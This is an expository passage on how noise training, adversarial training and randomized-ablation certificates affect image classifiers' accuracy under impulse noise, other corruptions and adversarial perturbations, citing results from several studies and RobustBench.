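Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch. With a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy on the impulse noise of ImageNet-C rose from 24% to 57%, although no training image contained impulse noise. When they drew the standard deviation at random from five values between 0.08 and 0.38, impulse-noise accuracy rose to 64%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 76% in both cases.

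Clipping may explain part of this transfer. At a standard deviation of 0.5, Gaussian noise pushes a mid-grey entry to black or white about 32% of the time, so training includes extreme values. But the milder mixture contained fewer of them and worked better, so clipping cannot be the whole explanation.

The training method also affects accuracy under impulse noise. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network from scratch with Gaussian noise on every image, drawing the standard deviation between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues report that this network's accuracy under impulse noise was 37.7%, compared with 34.7% for ordinary training. When they trained their own Inception v3 with Gaussian noise on half of the images and a standard deviation of 0.5, its accuracy rose from 38.5% to 60.8%.

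Yuan and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed training noise works better than Gaussian noise. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on the clean CIFAR-10 images and ten noisy copies of each, and repeated every experiment five times. For each value of α, they tried several noise strengths and kept the best. Cauchy noise (α = 1) was the best single choice in most of their datasets. Training with separate noisy copies for six values of α worked about as well.

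| Training noise, Yuan and colleagues | Impulse noise in CIFAR-10-C | Glass blur | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 33.4% | 60.5% |
| Gaussian | 63.0% | 58.3% | 65.3% |
| Six values of α | 74.2% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Cauchy | 75.6% | 66.6% | 68.9% |

Cauchy noise has an obvious advantage on the impulse-noise test because, once clipped, it contains salt-and-pepper noise. With γ = 0.1, it turns a mid-grey entry fully black or white about 13% of the time. The gain on glass blur, which contains no salt-and-pepper noise, is better evidence of a wider benefit.

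But the Gaussian baseline may have been weak. Kireev and colleagues reached 87.3% on the same impulse-noise images when they added Gaussian noise to half of the training images, and 76.8% when they added it to all of them. They used an 18-layer ResNet that performed much better overall, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. Still, their result suggests that the proportion of clean training images can matter as much as the shape of the noise.

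### Noise-trained networks under attack

Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Rusak and colleagues tested their noise-trained networks against adversarial perturbations. They used projected gradient descent under an L∞ limit of 0.001 and another gradient method under an L2 limit of 0.12. They also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from other researchers. Adversarial training uses perturbations computed against the network as it learns.

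| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Impulse noise, ImageNet-C | Attack, L2 at most 0.12 | Attack, L∞ at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 24% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 57% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 75.7% | 64% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 12% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

The adversarially trained network performs best under both attacks and worst under impulse noise. Gaussian training raised accuracy by 33 percentage points under impulse noise, but by only 8 to 10 points under attack.

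The attacks were also very weak. Their L∞ size of 0.001 is about a quarter of one eight-bit step, and the usual limit of 8/255 is 31 times as large. Rusak and colleagues only wanted to check that training on noise had not accidentally reduced adversarial robustness. Their result agrees with the modest gain that Ford and colleagues found for Gaussian training, while Sutton and colleagues found no benefit when they allowed much larger perturbations.

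These networks were trained on Gaussian noise. Training on salt-and-pepper noise might help even less, because a network can cope with isolated black and white values by learning to ignore them, and this would not help against an attacker who shifts every entry by 0.001.

The "adversarial noise" in the table lies between random noise and an ordinary attack, because the adversary can choose the distribution of the noise but not the particular change to each image. A small generator network turns random numbers into noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Training adjusts the generator so that its noise, at a fixed L2 size, raises the classifier's average loss as much as possible. The classifier trains on this noise, and a new generator replaces the old one at regular intervals.

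The choice of distribution gives the adversary only a small advantage. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the median L2 size needed to change a label was 39 with Gaussian noise and about 16 with the generator's noise. When the change was chosen for the individual image, a size of 0.12 was enough for about 45% of the images the network had labelled correctly. The Gaussian figure is 325 times larger, which is broadly in line with the factor of √d from high-dimensional geometry, 388 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

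After training on adversarial noise, the median size rose to 137 for Gaussian noise and 95 for noise from a newly trained generator, but accuracy under the L2 attack rose only from 41.1% to 50.1%. Even training on the worst independent noise therefore protects mainly against noise.

### Adversarial training with small and large limits

Adversarial training looks for the network weights w that solve

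minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of loss(x + r, y) over ‖r‖ ≤ ε ].

For each training image x, adversarial training uses a gradient attack to approximate the perturbation r, within a size limit ε, that most increases the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + r. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255 for L∞ or 0.5 for L2 because they want high robust accuracy at those limits.

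Kireev and colleagues tested which perturbation limit ε in adversarial training works best on common corruptions. After ordinary training, their 18-layer ResNet averaged 74.5% accuracy over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with an L∞ limit of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. At the smaller limit, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. A larger limit reduces clean accuracy more, and accuracy on corrupted images then falls with it.

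For L2 limits, they also report each corruption separately.

| L2 limit in training | Impulse noise | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 51.5% | 88.5% | 74.6% |
| 0.05 | 66.4% | 80.8% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 75.1% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 79.7% | 61.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 54.1% | 73.7% |

Accuracy under impulse noise improves most with the usual L2 limit of 0.5, although a limit of 0.1 gives the best average accuracy. Accuracy in fog falls steadily as the limit grows.

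The network trained with a limit of 0.1 gained 24 percentage points on the benchmark's impulse noise, whose average L2 size was 31 to 82 times that limit. Kireev and colleagues measured this size as 3.1 at the lowest severity and 8.2 at the highest, which corresponds to densities of about 0.01 to 0.07.

On CIFAR-10, the same training can improve robustness to both impulsive noise and adversarial perturbations. Kireev and colleagues used Auto-PGD, with L2 limits from 0.05 to 0.5, to attack the networks they had tuned for corruptions, and found them substantially more robust than an ordinary network. They used only the cross-entropy version of the attack, so the size of this gain is less certain than its direction. If impulsive noise is the only concern, adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images works better, giving 87.3% accuracy compared with 79.7% for adversarial training with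 the best L2 limit.

### Why the ImageNet results differ

Rusak and colleagues found that published adversarially trained ImageNet networks did worse on most corruptions. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50, and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a 152-layer ResNet with added denoising layers. Under impulse noise, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 12.4% for the ResNet-50 and from 29.6% to 24.8% for the larger network. Fog was the worst corruption for the larger network, whose accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

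Part of the disagreement comes from the perturbation limit, ε. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used existing adversarially trained networks without adjusting ε for corruptions. Adversarial training had already lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 15 percentage points. That loss does not fully explain the network's lower accuracy under impulse noise, because it kept only about 20% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 31%.

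The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the dataset. Kireev and colleagues repeated their search for the best limit ε on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Ordinary training scored 47.5% on the corrupted images, compared with 47.7% for adversarial training with the best L∞ limit and 48.4% with the best L2 limit. Tuning the limit avoided the losses that Rusak and colleagues saw, but it did not reproduce the large gain on CIFAR-10. The stronger corruptions in the ImageNet version of the benchmark may also contribute to this difference.

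In both studies, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. A plausible reason is that the network learns to ignore small differences between pixel values, and these corruptions make every difference small. At the densities in CIFAR-10-C, impulsive noise lowers the average contrast too little for this to matter much.

Whether adversarial training helps or harms can depend on the type of limit placed on the perturbations. On corrupted MNIST digits, Rusak and colleagues found that an ordinary network was 96% accurate under impulse noise, but the same network was only 55% accurate after L∞ adversarial training. In a different pair of networks, the ordinary one scored 96% and the one trained with L2 perturbations scored 97%. The L∞ result resembles the collapse in accuracy that Ford and colleagues had seen under pepper noise.

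The L∞-trained network is also weak against sparse attacks. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) compares published results for an attack that needs no gradients. The attack had to alter a median of nine pixels to change the label from an ordinary digit classifier, but only four for the L∞-trained one. Training against small changes to every pixel had made the classifier more vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels, whether they were chosen at random or by an attacker.

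### The corruption ranking on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, has a table for CIFAR-10-C whose "Robust accuracy" column gives average accuracy on corrupted images, not accuracy under attack. In August 2025, the table contained 23 networks, and the one with ordinary training was last. Several networks were adversarially trained. Five entries allow a useful comparison, and the four of these that were adversarially trained come from the same paper and use the same architecture, a very large wide ResNet.

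| Training | Extra training data | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smaller network | No | 94.78% | 73.46% | 21.3 points |
| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | No | 85.29% | 76.37% | 8.9 points |
| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | Yes | 91.10% | 81.84% | 9.3 points |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | No | 90.90% | 84.90% | 6.0 points |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | Yes | 94.74% | 87.68% | 7.1 points |

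Adversarial training reduced the accuracy lost to corruption by more than half. With the L∞ limit and no extra data, however, lower clean accuracy offset most of this benefit. Extra data raised accuracy by 5.8 points on clean images and 5.5 points on corrupted ones. This supports Kireev and colleagues' explanation that training with the usual L∞ limit does poorly on corruptions mainly because it lowers clean accuracy so much.

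The adversarially trained networks are larger than the ordinary one, which may explain part of their advantage. Two entries without adversarial training share first place for corruptions, with 92.78%. One is an ensemble of networks with 95% of their weights removed, and the other is a network trained with data augmentation and injected noise. The table gives only averages over all corruptions, so it doesn't show which network handles impulse noise best.

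### Voting over random subsets of pixels

Levine and Feizi developed a defence against sparse attacks that comes with a certificate. Their method, randomized ablation, works as follows:

1. Choose k of the image's pixels at random and mark all the others as missing. The code for a missing pixel differs from that of every possible colour, including black.
2. Let a network trained on such incomplete images choose a class.
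3. Repeat with thousands of other random choices, and return the class with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker changes ρ of the d pixels. If none of the k retained pixels is among them, the incomplete image is exactly the same as before and so is the vote. Only choices that include a changed pixel can produce a different vote, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. No class can gain or lose more than this share. If a class has more than ½ + Δ of the votes on the original image, it still has a majority after any change to ρ pixels.

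For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 1,024. With k = 75 and one changed pixel, Δ is 75/1,024, or about 7.3%, so a class with 60% of the votes keeps at least 52.7%. With seven changed pixels, Δ is about 41.4%, and the class needs more than 91.4% of the votes to guarantee that it keeps a majority. With ten, Δ exceeds 50%, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee this.

The last column of the table gives the largest number of changed pixels for which the formula can ever guarantee a result. The other figures are from Levine and Feizi, who used 10,000 random choices for each certificate and a confidence level of 95%.

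| Retained pixels k | Clean accuracy | Median certified number of changed pixels | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.41% | 6 | 27 |
| 50 | 74.21% | 7 | 13 |
| 75 | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 80.91% | 6 | 6 |
| 125 | 83.25% | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |

Retaining more pixels makes each vote more accurate but lets an attacker influence more of the votes. When k is 100 or more, at least half of the test images reach the formula's maximum, so a better network could not raise the median.

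At k = 75, at least half of all test images keep their correct label no matter how an attacker changes any seven pixels. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is only 6.0% accurate after an attack on five pixels. Ablation lowers clean accuracy, however, and the same architecture without it reached 93.02%. These certificates are an early result from 2019 and don't show what is possible now.

Impulsive noise can serve the same purpose as ablation. Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed a voting method that keeps each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random value, which is random-valued impulse noise. According to Levine and Feizi, the method's median certificate was four pixels on MNIST, compared with eight for ablation. On ImageNet it was a single entry, compared with 16 whole pixels.

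The difference arises because a network that receives random values cannot distinguish them from the genuine entries. Levine and Feizi calculate that, for an ImageNet-sized picture with about a tenth of the entries retained, the noisy version carries about 51,000 bits of information about the original and the ablated version about 116,000. Their calculation assumes that all pictures are equally likely, which is not true of photographs, but the ablated version of a photograph should still carry more information than the noisy one.

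A certificate for seven pixels gives little assurance against ordinary impulsive noise, which damages many more. At p = 0.05, a random choice of 75 pixels would include about four damaged ones if the noise replaces whole pixels and eleven if it replaces single channel values, and the network was not trained on damaged pixels. A program could first mark isolated black and white values as missing, which might work well because the network already classifies images with more than 90% of their pixels missing. An attacker could evade this filter by choosing less extreme colours.
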